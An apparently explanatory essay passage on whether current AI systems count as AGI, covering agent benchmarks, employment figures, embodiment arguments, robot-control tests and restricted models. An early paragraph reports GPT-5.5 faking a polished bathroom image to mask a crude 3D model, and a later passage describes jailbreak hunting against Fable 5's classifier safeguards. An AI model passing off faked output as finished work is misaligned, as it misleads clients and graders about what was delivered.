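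Scores also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI that opened and inspected the files as a client would. The Center calibrated it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how good the newest ones were. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, and an AI judge tends to be bad at the same things as the AI worker.

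Harnesses also differ from test to test, and developers tune them to different degrees. The RLI's critic agent sends bad work back before a reviewer sees it. Epoch allowed one attempt, which went unchecked unless the model reviewed its own work unprompted. Some of Fable 5.2's failures at Epoch came from relying on first attempts, so a critic might have raised its score. Epoch's setup is the better test of what happens if a manager gives an agent a login and leaves it alone, and the RLI's of what a company could achieve by setting up the agent properly.

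The top system differs from test to test. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost. Kan and colleagues rank it first on GDPx but call it bad at software engineering. On Epoch's tasks it was 17 points behind. If we cannot use one set of professional tasks to predict which model will do better on another, we should be careful about using any of them to predict how a model would do in an untested job.

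### Adoption and employment

Most employers do not yet depend on AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown.

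These figures are evidence against the claim that employers can already put an AI worker into most jobs, but weaker evidence about the newest systems. Fable 5.2 had been on sale for less than a month when Fortune published its article, and the model McKinsey's respondents knew best may have passed fewer than one in ten RLI projects.

Freelance markets should react to AI early. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that more types of project now call for AI and that clients combine tasks in ways they did not before. AI-related projects also have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients seem to be changing what they hire freelancers for rather than ceasing to hire them. But both OpenAI and Upwork have an interest in that conclusion, and the number of other projects could have fallen even if AI-related projects have larger budgets.

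It is hard to tell which job losses are caused by AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that companies blame on AI, and the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) multiplies such cuts by average salaries to estimate lost wages. This estimate depends on companies giving the real reasons for their cuts, but a company that hired too many people may blame AI because it looks better.

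Dutch figures show that self-employment can fall for reasons other than AI. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Netherlands had 62,000 fewer self-employed workers than a year earlier. The main cause was stricter enforcement of the rules against disguising employees as contractors. The number of self-employed young people in creative and language occupations, where AI might matter most, fell from 13,000 to 11,000, but the national statistics office does not say whether AI played a part.

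### Which readings of the economic definition the results support

If "most" means more than half of the tasks that people do at a computer, current systems are close. GDPval is the strongest evidence for this, since models had nearly matched professionals on its self-contained tasks by 2025. The best results on the RLI and Agents' Last Exam are slightly below half, and if the RLI score keeps doubling every three months, it will pass 50% by about the end of 2026. METR's results are also evidence for this, but only for software tasks and only at a 50% success rate.

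The answer is very different if "most" means 90% of whole jobs. Epoch's test is direct evidence that current systems don't meet that standard, at least for research staff, and AA-Briefcase is evidence that they don't meet it for office projects that run for weeks. OpenAI's 46% falls between the two readings. Agents that finish nearly half of the short tasks in a research job are valuable, but the company still needs someone to do the rest.

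These measures test only what a system can do through a computer, so they cannot show that it meets a definition of AGI in which "work" includes physical jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) accepts a narrower definition, in which AGI matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, but acknowledges that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

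The evidence is weakest on whether these systems "outperform" people, because few of these tests combine quality, price and reliability. OpenAI reports one good measure of reliability. In a test of financial and business analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. An employer would still have to check the model's answers, because there is no way to know in advance which questions it will sometimes get wrong.

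Checking the AI's work also adds to its price. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 limit per RLI project as Fable 5 and spent all of it each time, a success rate of 41.3% would mean about $363 in computing for each acceptable project, compared with a median of $200 for the freelancer. If it spent only $50 each time, the computing would cost about $121 per acceptable project, and the AI would be cheaper only if the client paid less than about $79 per acceptable project for checking.

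## Whether general intelligence requires a body

Some people argue that a system that did every desk job perfectly would still not be AGI if it could not do physical tasks such as unblocking a drain. They have three different objections, which they often conflate. The scope objection is that much human work is physical, so a system confined to software cannot do most of it. The grounding objection is that nothing can understand the world without sensing it and acting in it. The evidence objection is that we cannot tell whether a system has common sense until we have watched it cope with a real place, such as a stranger's kitchen.

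Answering one objection may not answer the others. A system with a robot body, for instance, could do physical work, but a critic could still doubt that it understood the work.

### Work that people cannot do at a desk

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Dingel and Neiman used official surveys of what each occupation involves and ruled out those that typically require handling objects, driving, working outdoors or dealing with the public in person.

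The other 63% is only a rough measure of physical work. It includes some jobs that people do on site mainly because the customers are there. Dingel and Neiman also counted teaching as work that people can do from home, which seems doubtful for teachers of six-year-olds. Physical jobs also include some desk work, such as writing quotes for plumbers and writing notes for nurses.

A system that outperformed people at every job they can do from home, and at nothing else, would cover 46% of paid work measured by wages. That falls short of "most" if OpenAI's economic definition applies to all paid work. The system could pass half by also doing the paperwork in other jobs, such as plumbers' quotes and nurses' notes, but people would still have to do the physical work.

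The scope objection therefore succeeds against that definition, unless "work" means work at a computer. It is a much weaker argument about intelligence, because much of what keeps machines out of physical jobs has nothing to do with thinking. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) points out that robots must run for hours without breaking down, cost little enough to build and repair, and be safe to stand next to. A roboticist quoted in ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* thinks that solving the "generalized robot brain" would be only about 20% of the way to any real impact.

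### Why some definitions leave out physical skill

Morris and colleagues deliberately left physical tasks out of the Levels of AGI. They observe that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities, and say that physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They allow that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge, which would make having a body a step toward AGI without making it part of the definition.

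Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch for a different reason. They want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

The line between physical and mental abilities is hard to draw. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024, and Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly steering them by remote control. If so, the robots' arms and hands were good enough to serve drinks, and what they mainly lacked was the ability to control them without a person. Hendrycks and colleagues' own list of abilities includes moving a pointer quickly and accurately, and playing along in time with a beat. Judging how hard to grip a wet glass seems to be at least as much a mental ability as moving a pointer.

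Their reason therefore justifies ignoring weak motors and poor cameras, but not necessarily a system's skill in using good ones. Burnell and colleagues seem more consistent on this point because they include motor control in their list of abilities.

Roboticists increasingly use a separate term, "physical AGI". Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, told WIRED that her team is working toward "physical AGI", meaning a robot that can do anything a human can. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also treats physical AGI as a separate goal. Roboticists would not need the word "physical" if everyone already took AGI to include physical skill.

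### Whether understanding depends on sensing and acting

The classic statement of the grounding objection is Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad concludes that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols. In his account, a child who has learned to pick out horses and stripes by sight can then recognize a zebra from its description as a horse with stripes.

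In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings, and comparatively little time to add language and expert knowledge. He inferred that language and expertise must be fairly simple once an animal can sense and react. He therefore built robots that responded directly to their sensors, on the principle that the world is its own best model.

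Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is more concerned with how a system learns. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) argues that people and animals learn a world model, which they use to predict what will happen next and what their actions would change. They learn much of it by watching. LeCun has also calculated that a four-year-old has seen at least as much data as a large language model gets from text. Strictly speaking, this is an argument for learning from video, which a system can do without a body.

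Brooks's inference has held up worst. AI systems learned to write essays and prove theorems while robots still struggled to pick up a can, so language and expertise evidently can be developed without a body. He was right, though, that physical skills are the harder problem, which surprised many people.

Harnad's dictionary is a poor description of a frontier model, because current models learn from images as well as text and can pick out horses and stripes. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that newer models use images for more than attaching labels. Models controlled a robot arm using camera images, which were then replaced with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests the images had given them spatial information missing from the descriptions.

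The best reply to LeCun is that a model trained mostly on text, images and code can already do some things in the physical world. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Astra's fifth or so attempt was very good. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI did not design Astra to interact with the physical world. It is hard to see how a system that knew only how words relate to other words could learn to do this so quickly.

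However, the models' spatial understanding has large gaps. Berman and colleagues had several models steer a four-legged robot once around an office corridor using only its camera. Every model failed, though a person new to the building could do it. Some models passed an opening without detecting it, and others continued as if they had turned a corner when they had not.

The strong form of the grounding objection, that a system without a body cannot understand anything about the physical world, is therefore hard to defend. A weaker form, that acting in the world may teach a system things it would learn slowly or badly from text and pictures, is plausible. Some philosophers will still say that no amount of successful behavior proves understanding, but that doubt applies to robots as much as to chatbots, so it does not show that general intelligence requires a body.

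### What severe paralysis shows

Chen and colleagues reject the requirement of a body and argue that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. They give three examples. People would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and they would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and his paralysis did not reduce his intelligence.

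In the comments at Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that this treats Hawking as though he had no body. He also thinks it is unfair to accuse critics of bias toward humans, because many of them would call some mollusks intelligent. As he understands it, people who ask for embodiment want a system that receives feedback from its surroundings and adapts to it.

Hawking's history supports the first complaint. He was 21 when doctors diagnosed motor neurone disease, so he had already spent two decades walking around and handling things. The disease largely spares the senses, and he continued to see, hear and feel. His case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing almost all movement, but not that anyone could acquire it without a body.

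Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, are a better test. Many of them never crawl or walk, yet their intelligence is usually normal. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and learned language through touch. These cases suggest that a child can develop general intelligence with very little movement, or without sight and hearing. But the children with weak muscles can see, and Keller could move and feel. There are no cases of people who grew up with no senses and no way to act, so we cannot learn from human cases what would happen to such a mind. The thought experiments do not answer this either, because the brain in the vat presumably developed in a body first, and the alien has a life beyond its radio messages.

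The analogy therefore rebuts the claim that general intelligence includes the ability to move, but not the arguments of Harnad and LeCun, which are about how a mind gets its knowledge.

Conner's point about feedback is easier to answer than he suggests. If feedback is what matters, a harness can supply it without a body. A coding agent that corrects its program after an error message already adapts to feedback from its environment, though not a physical one. A bare model answering one prompt gets no such feedback.

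### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested the best-known physical test of AI, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee with whatever is there. In 2022 Gary Marcus extended the test to working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Both tests are attractive because they require common sense. People know without being told that the coffee is probably in a cupboard, and that the mug goes under the spout before they press the button.

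One reply is that we can test common sense by asking questions. Hendrycks and colleagues ask, for example, what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. GPT-4 already earned full marks for common sense in 2023.

But a written question also shows a model what to think about, whereas in a kitchen the model has to notice this itself. In one of Berman and colleagues' trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real four-legged robot down a hallway, using a camera view with a crosshair drawn on it. It recognized a small trash can ahead, reasoned that the can was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair, and steered the robot into it. The robot's leg caught on the can and dragged it a couple of meters. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the reflection. Both models could surely have explained in writing that robots should avoid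 trash cans and that glass reflects. The evidence objection is right that written answers can fail to reveal this kind of mistake.

Failing the coffee test does not show a lack of common sense, since Hawking would have failed it. A success may not show much either. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with a roboticist whose household challenges included putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Robots completed the challenges within months, after people steered a robot through each task hundreds of times and trained a model on the recordings. Wozniak's test is harder to train for because it takes place in an unfamiliar home, but a company could probably overcome that with recordings from enough kitchens.

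Physical tests also measure thinking and dexterity together. RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, briefly ranked Astra above specialized robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well at tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and badly at tasks that needed precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. With a few more precision tasks, another model might have come first.

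An experiment can test a model's practical sense without testing its dexterity. Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* describes how Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and had them help deliver butter in an office. The robot could only drive, turn and take pictures, so poor dexterity could not explain the models' failures. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, against 95% for people using the same controls. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but the experiment's design is a good way to answer the evidence objection.

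A version of the coffee test could work the same way, with the system directing a person who wears a camera in an unfamiliar kitchen. The person would have to follow the instructions literally, because guessing where the filters are would substitute the person's common sense for the system's. This version would not require a robot, so current models could take it.

### A robot as one more tool

If a browser counts as part of a system, a robot seems to count as well. The model requests a movement just as it requests a web page, and gets a camera image as the result. On this view, a system without a body lacks a piece of equipment, like an office worker without a printer, and someone who already accepts tools has no principled reason to exclude the robot.

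A model given a body may still be unable to use it. In Berman and colleagues' tests, no model ever got a collapsed humanoid to stand up, even when it could write a control program or train one. The available robots are not the main obstacle. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, notes that a humanoid has run 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, but that no robot can reliably do a household's laundry. A model without a body therefore lacks equipment, which is easy to buy, and also the skill to use it, which is harder to obtain.

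Controlling a robot also differs from using a browser in how quickly the model must respond. A web page stays where it is while the model generates its next action, but a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance in real time. Berman and colleagues' models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the experimenters paused the simulation between calls. Outside a simulation, a faster system, usually a separately trained controller, has to keep the robot balanced.

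Such a controller again raises the question of borrowed intelligence. The policy of counting general-purpose tools and excluding help prepared for a particular test gives sensible answers. A walking controller that comes with the robot should count, since people do not plan each adjustment of their ankles either, but a controller trained on the test's own tasks should be excluded.

In one experiment, Berman and colleagues paired language models with MolmoAct, a neural network trained to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. The language model could accept or change each movement MolmoAct proposed. On 40 kitchen tasks familiar to MolmoAct, every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone, so the successes can't be attributed to the language models. On three new tasks, MolmoAct alone failed every one, but Claude Mythos Preview completed a significant share of them by supervising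 it, so the language model did contribute in those cases.

Tasks a robot performs under human control should never count as evidence of the machine's general intelligence. The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* reports that most humanoids on show either had a person steering them or could do only a narrow set of chores. When the company 1X launched Neo, a humanoid for the home, someone off to the side was controlling it, so the intelligence behind its tidying was the operator's.

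Fung also objects to treating robots as tools because physical skills can't be installed like an app. A laundry robot with fixed arms can reach forward without falling over, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to do the same. A model that has learned to use one body may therefore have to learn again with the next. This is true, but people have only one body each, so it would be unfair to require a system to master every robot on the market. It should be enough to control one versatile body about as well as a person controls theirs.

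As with puzzle games, the software between the model and the task can greatly change the result. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a test by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost about $164 in computing per attempt. Robocurve then let it adjust the speed of movement and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, took a median of 4 minutes and cost about $13 per attempt. The model was the same, so the original failures don't show that it was incapable of the task.

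### How well current systems control robots

The clearest recent evidence about general-purpose models comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Nine models each wrote code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model practiced ten household and light industrial tasks five times each, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. For each task, it then faced ten new scenes with changes to the room, lighting and task details.

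GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking past packages without moving them. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of these four tasks but only 21 of the other 60.

Grasping was the main weakness. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Laurente-Ticong adds that every model that got a box onto a shelf did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although Artificial Analysis had told them it was fragile. One of the ten tasks was pouring water through a coffee dripper, which is only a small part of Wozniak's test because the robot did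 not have to find the kettle in someone else's house.

Longer jobs are much harder. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* reports on Robots' Last Exam, which simulates whole workflows based on an official American classification of occupations, in places such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. With free-floating grippers, Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 workflows and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. When the models had to control the arms and joints of a simulated robot, none of the nine completed any.

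| Test | What controlled the movements | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-6.2 Astra's code, with a separate balance controller | Ten short tasks in simulation | 61 of 100 episodes |
| Robots' Last Exam | Fable 5.2, with free-floating grippers | Whole workflows in simulation | 5 of 16 |
| Robots' Last Exam | Any of nine models, with a simulated robot body | Whole workflows in simulation | 0 of 16 |
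| Mercedes-Benz trial | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting car parts in working factories | 96% |

The difference between the two versions of Robots' Last Exam supports treating control of a body as a separate difficulty from knowing how to do a job. Fable 5.2 evidently knew how to do at least five of the jobs but could not do them with real joints. However, it failed the other eleven even with grippers that could go anywhere, so the difficulty of controlling a body does not explain all of its failures.

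These results may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground's business is evaluating robot models, so it has some interest in the field looking active, but an 18-point rise in three months is large.

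The highest figure in the table, 96%, comes from a specialized system. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In the factory trial, Apollo 2 humanoids took loose parts from bulk containers and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the trial took place at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, and that the robots improved markedly over a few weeks of extra training. A trial on a working production line is more convincing than one in a laboratory, but if the 96% applies to each tray, a robot that fills 100 trays in a shift gets about four wrong.

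The trial is also weak evidence about performance on other tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but screwed in a bulb in only 36% and managed a dustpan in 32%. Google says version 2.5 succeeds 30% to 100% more often, depending on the task, but even doubling the dustpan rate would bring it to only 64%.

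UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that, according to Parada, developers currently have to choose between high accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different things. A person on a production line doesn't have to make that choice, because she can fill trays almost without error and also sweep up the screws when somebody drops a box of them.

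## Limits on what a system may reach and who may use it

A production worker can sign for a delivery, look up an order and ask a colleague where the spare trays are because her employer allows it. AI systems often lack this permission, and some people see that as a reason to deny that they are AGI. A system without a login, a budget, internal records, legal standing or colleagues who answer its messages can't do an employee's job.

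A separate complaint is that people outside the AI companies often cannot use the strongest models. A developer may keep a model to itself, offer it only to chosen partners, or sell a version with safeguards that send some requests elsewhere. Unlike missing logins, which limit what a system can do, withholding a model limits what outsiders can learn about it.

### Ability without opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes specific from general abilities. A tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from a court without a racquet, she has only the general ability, which comes from her training. Similarly, a pianist whose piano is in storage still has the general ability to play, which is what matters to someone booking her for a concert.

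If a bookkeeping agent would file an invoice correctly once it had the password for the accounts, it has the general ability, and a definition based on what a system can do should give it credit. This holds even if the owner never intends to provide the password. A pianist who will never own a piano again can still play, at least until her skill fades from lack of practice, which does not happen to a model with fixed weights.

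The comparison with the pianist is weaker when it comes to evidence. We know that she can play because people have heard her. Lacking a piano doesn't show that a person could play one. Missing access therefore excuses a system's failure only if the system has shown the ability elsewhere, in conditions much like those of the job.

Testers can easily provide some kinds of access. They can copy a company's records, create a login, or give the agent a small budget and see whether it pays the right suppliers. Colleagues are harder to provide. AA-Briefcase includes emails and chat threads but no one the agent can question, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that involve working directly with the client. High scores on these tests are weak evidence that an agent could get what it needs from a busy colleague, so we can't assume that it has this ability and lacks only access to colleagues.

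Legal standing is not an ability. A person with a surgeon's skill but no license is not allowed to operate, and a system that drafts a flawless contract may still need a person to sign it. A fair test would judge the system by the quality of the contract, even if the system has no authority to sign it.

A lack of permission is sometimes evidence about ability. A new bookkeeper may get authority to make payments after a few months of good work. If a company has tried an agent for a year and still doesn't let it pay invoices because it paid some twice, the agent has had a similar chance to show it can do the job.

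### From connectors to the screen

Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* distinguishes two senses of "general ability", one that a person has even without the opportunity to use it and one that works in a wide range of circumstances. A tennis player who can serve only on a well-kept court without wind still has that ability at home, so it is general in the first sense but not the second. AGI needs abilities that work in many circumstances, including offices whose software nobody has adapted for AI.

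Until recently, agents depended heavily on such adaptation. Brockman told Stratechery that the past two years had been a "connector era". To let an agent use a program, engineers had to connect the agent to the program's API, an interface that lets other software send it commands. An API may expose only some of what a person can do in the program, and many programs have no API, so agents could not use them at all. An agent could therefore fail to run a company's payroll because it lacked access to the software, and the failure would not show whether its model understood payroll.

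Brockman thinks direct computer use, which OpenAI had in mind as early as November 2015, is changing this. The model looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, which he describes as "almost this universal connector". GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on one test of computer use. But as computer use improves, the lack of an API becomes a weaker excuse for failure, because the system can use the program the way an employee does.

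The remaining limits are increasingly ones people choose. Brockman says OpenAI is still working on guardrails, oversight and ways to track what agents do inside a company. Until those exist, a company might reasonably give an agent fewer permissions than it gives a clerk, even if the agent would do the work just as well.

### Why potential counts and deployment does not

Under one of the principles in "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, a system that has demonstrated the required tasks at the required level is AGI even if no one has deployed it. They argue that deployment also depends on legal, social, ethical and safety considerations, which are not technical limits on the system. A definition would require deployment if it were based on how many workers AI has replaced, rather than how many it could replace.

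Events in June 2026 show why it is sensible not to make deployment a requirement for AGI. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. It therefore disabled both models for all customers and announced this on June 12, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on July 1. If AGI required deployment, a system could have stopped being AGI in June and become AGI again less than three weeks later, with no change to its weights.

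The main objection is that nobody can verify untested potential. Morris and colleagues partly answer this by requiring a demonstration, not just a developer's confidence, but they do not say who has to see the demonstration. They add that testers can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Finding such tasks is much easier when many people can try the system on their own work, and developers have little reason to publicize the failures they find. The public is therefore likely to hear more about a withheld model's successes than its failures.

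A developer's demonstration may also make a system look better than it is in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but they think it may be only Competent in practice because most users struggle to write prompts that produce its best work. They want tests to approximate how people use a system, which is harder before anyone outside the company has used it.

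### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model produced 181 working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a program that gave Mythos Preview to organizations responsible for important software. They included eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations.

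Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be warranted. He also looked into an Anthropic researcher's claim that the company had found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. In OpenBSD's public records, he found a recent fix surrounded by 27-year-old code. Outsiders can therefore sometimes check a feat without having the model, though most office work leaves no such public record. The fix shows that the bug was real, but not how much of the search the model did by itself.

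On June 9, Anthropic released a successor in two forms, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its system card as two configurations of one model. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. An Anthropic product manager told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

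In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. On a test of scientific research in November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

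Someone who wants to know how well Mythos 5.2 writes contracts can give the work to Fable 5.2, so the objection that outsiders cannot test the strongest models is weak in this case.

Whether the two configurations have the same abilities depends on whether we judge the weights alone or the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal makeup, and wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so both can hack if we judge only those. But the whole Fable 5 system includes the classifiers, and it cannot do everything that Mythos 5 can. Anyone who credits a system with the tools in its harness should also take the harness's filters into account.

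### Who proved the Navier–Stokes result

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The proof shows that the speed of a fluid that starts at rest, with only a smooth force acting on it, can grow without limit in a finite time.

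It would be easy to credit the proof to Astra, OpenAI's best-known model at the time. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that it came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that the work relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The work was divided as follows:

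| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Earlier published work on how such a breakdown could occur |
| OpenAI staff | Chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided where to concentrate the agents |
| About 10,000 agents running on the internal model | Found the proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
| Codex | Combined useful ideas from different groups of agents |
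| GPT-6 Astra | Wrote and verified the proof in the formal language Lean, in another 17 hours |

Even "the internal model" is a simplification, because OpenAI was still training it and switched the agents to a newer version partway through.

OpenAI's staff do not seem to have supplied the answer. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always behave smoothly and others to disprove it, so the prompts did not reveal which was right. But when about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They directed the work much as the head of a research group does, so some of the judgment behind the result was human.

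OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumor turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on related questions. Buckmaster says in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that they had been putting all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

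The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its new ‘Astra’ AI model made breakthroughs* (2026) reports that an internal version of Astra solved or made substantial progress on ten open mathematical problems. The newspaper credits another result, the disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May, to an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model. A list of everything "OpenAI's AI" has achieved in mathematics could therefore make the work of several systems look like the work of one.

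A newer model can also get credit for older models' results. AGI Society compared Astra with a range of proposed tests for general intelligence, and for the Turing test it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It labels the entry clearly. Astra can probably do what its predecessors could, but the comparison assumes this without testing it.

Most definitions of AGI require one system to have the whole range of abilities. The internal model and Astra could count as one system if OpenAI ran them together on many kinds of work, even if no customer could buy the combination. But a proof does not show whether the combination could also do a company's bookkeeping.

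### What outsiders can examine

Lean checks every step of a proof by computer, so outsiders can verify the Navier–Stokes proof without access to the model that found it. Quanta Magazine explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original question. Lean's check also doesn't show how much of the work the agents did on their own. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, but most people have to rely on OpenAI's account.

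Anthropic let outsiders test its new safeguards before or around the launch of Fable 5. Participants in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on almost any request. They did not find one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief testing period. These tests matter for safety, but they do not show whether the model could do a lawyer's job.

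Reports from early customers provide some evidence about ordinary work. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, and that the same change would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic chose which reports to publish, so they are not a fair sample.

Independent evaluators have since tested the Fable models on freelance projects, research and robotics. Security and biology researchers can apply for versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days by default. This could worry evaluators who want to keep their test questions secret, although Anthropic says it does not train on the data.

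When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, outsiders knew much less about the model behind it. They could check the mathematics, but they could not test the model on routine tasks to see whether it made basic mistakes.

### Whether a refusal is an inability

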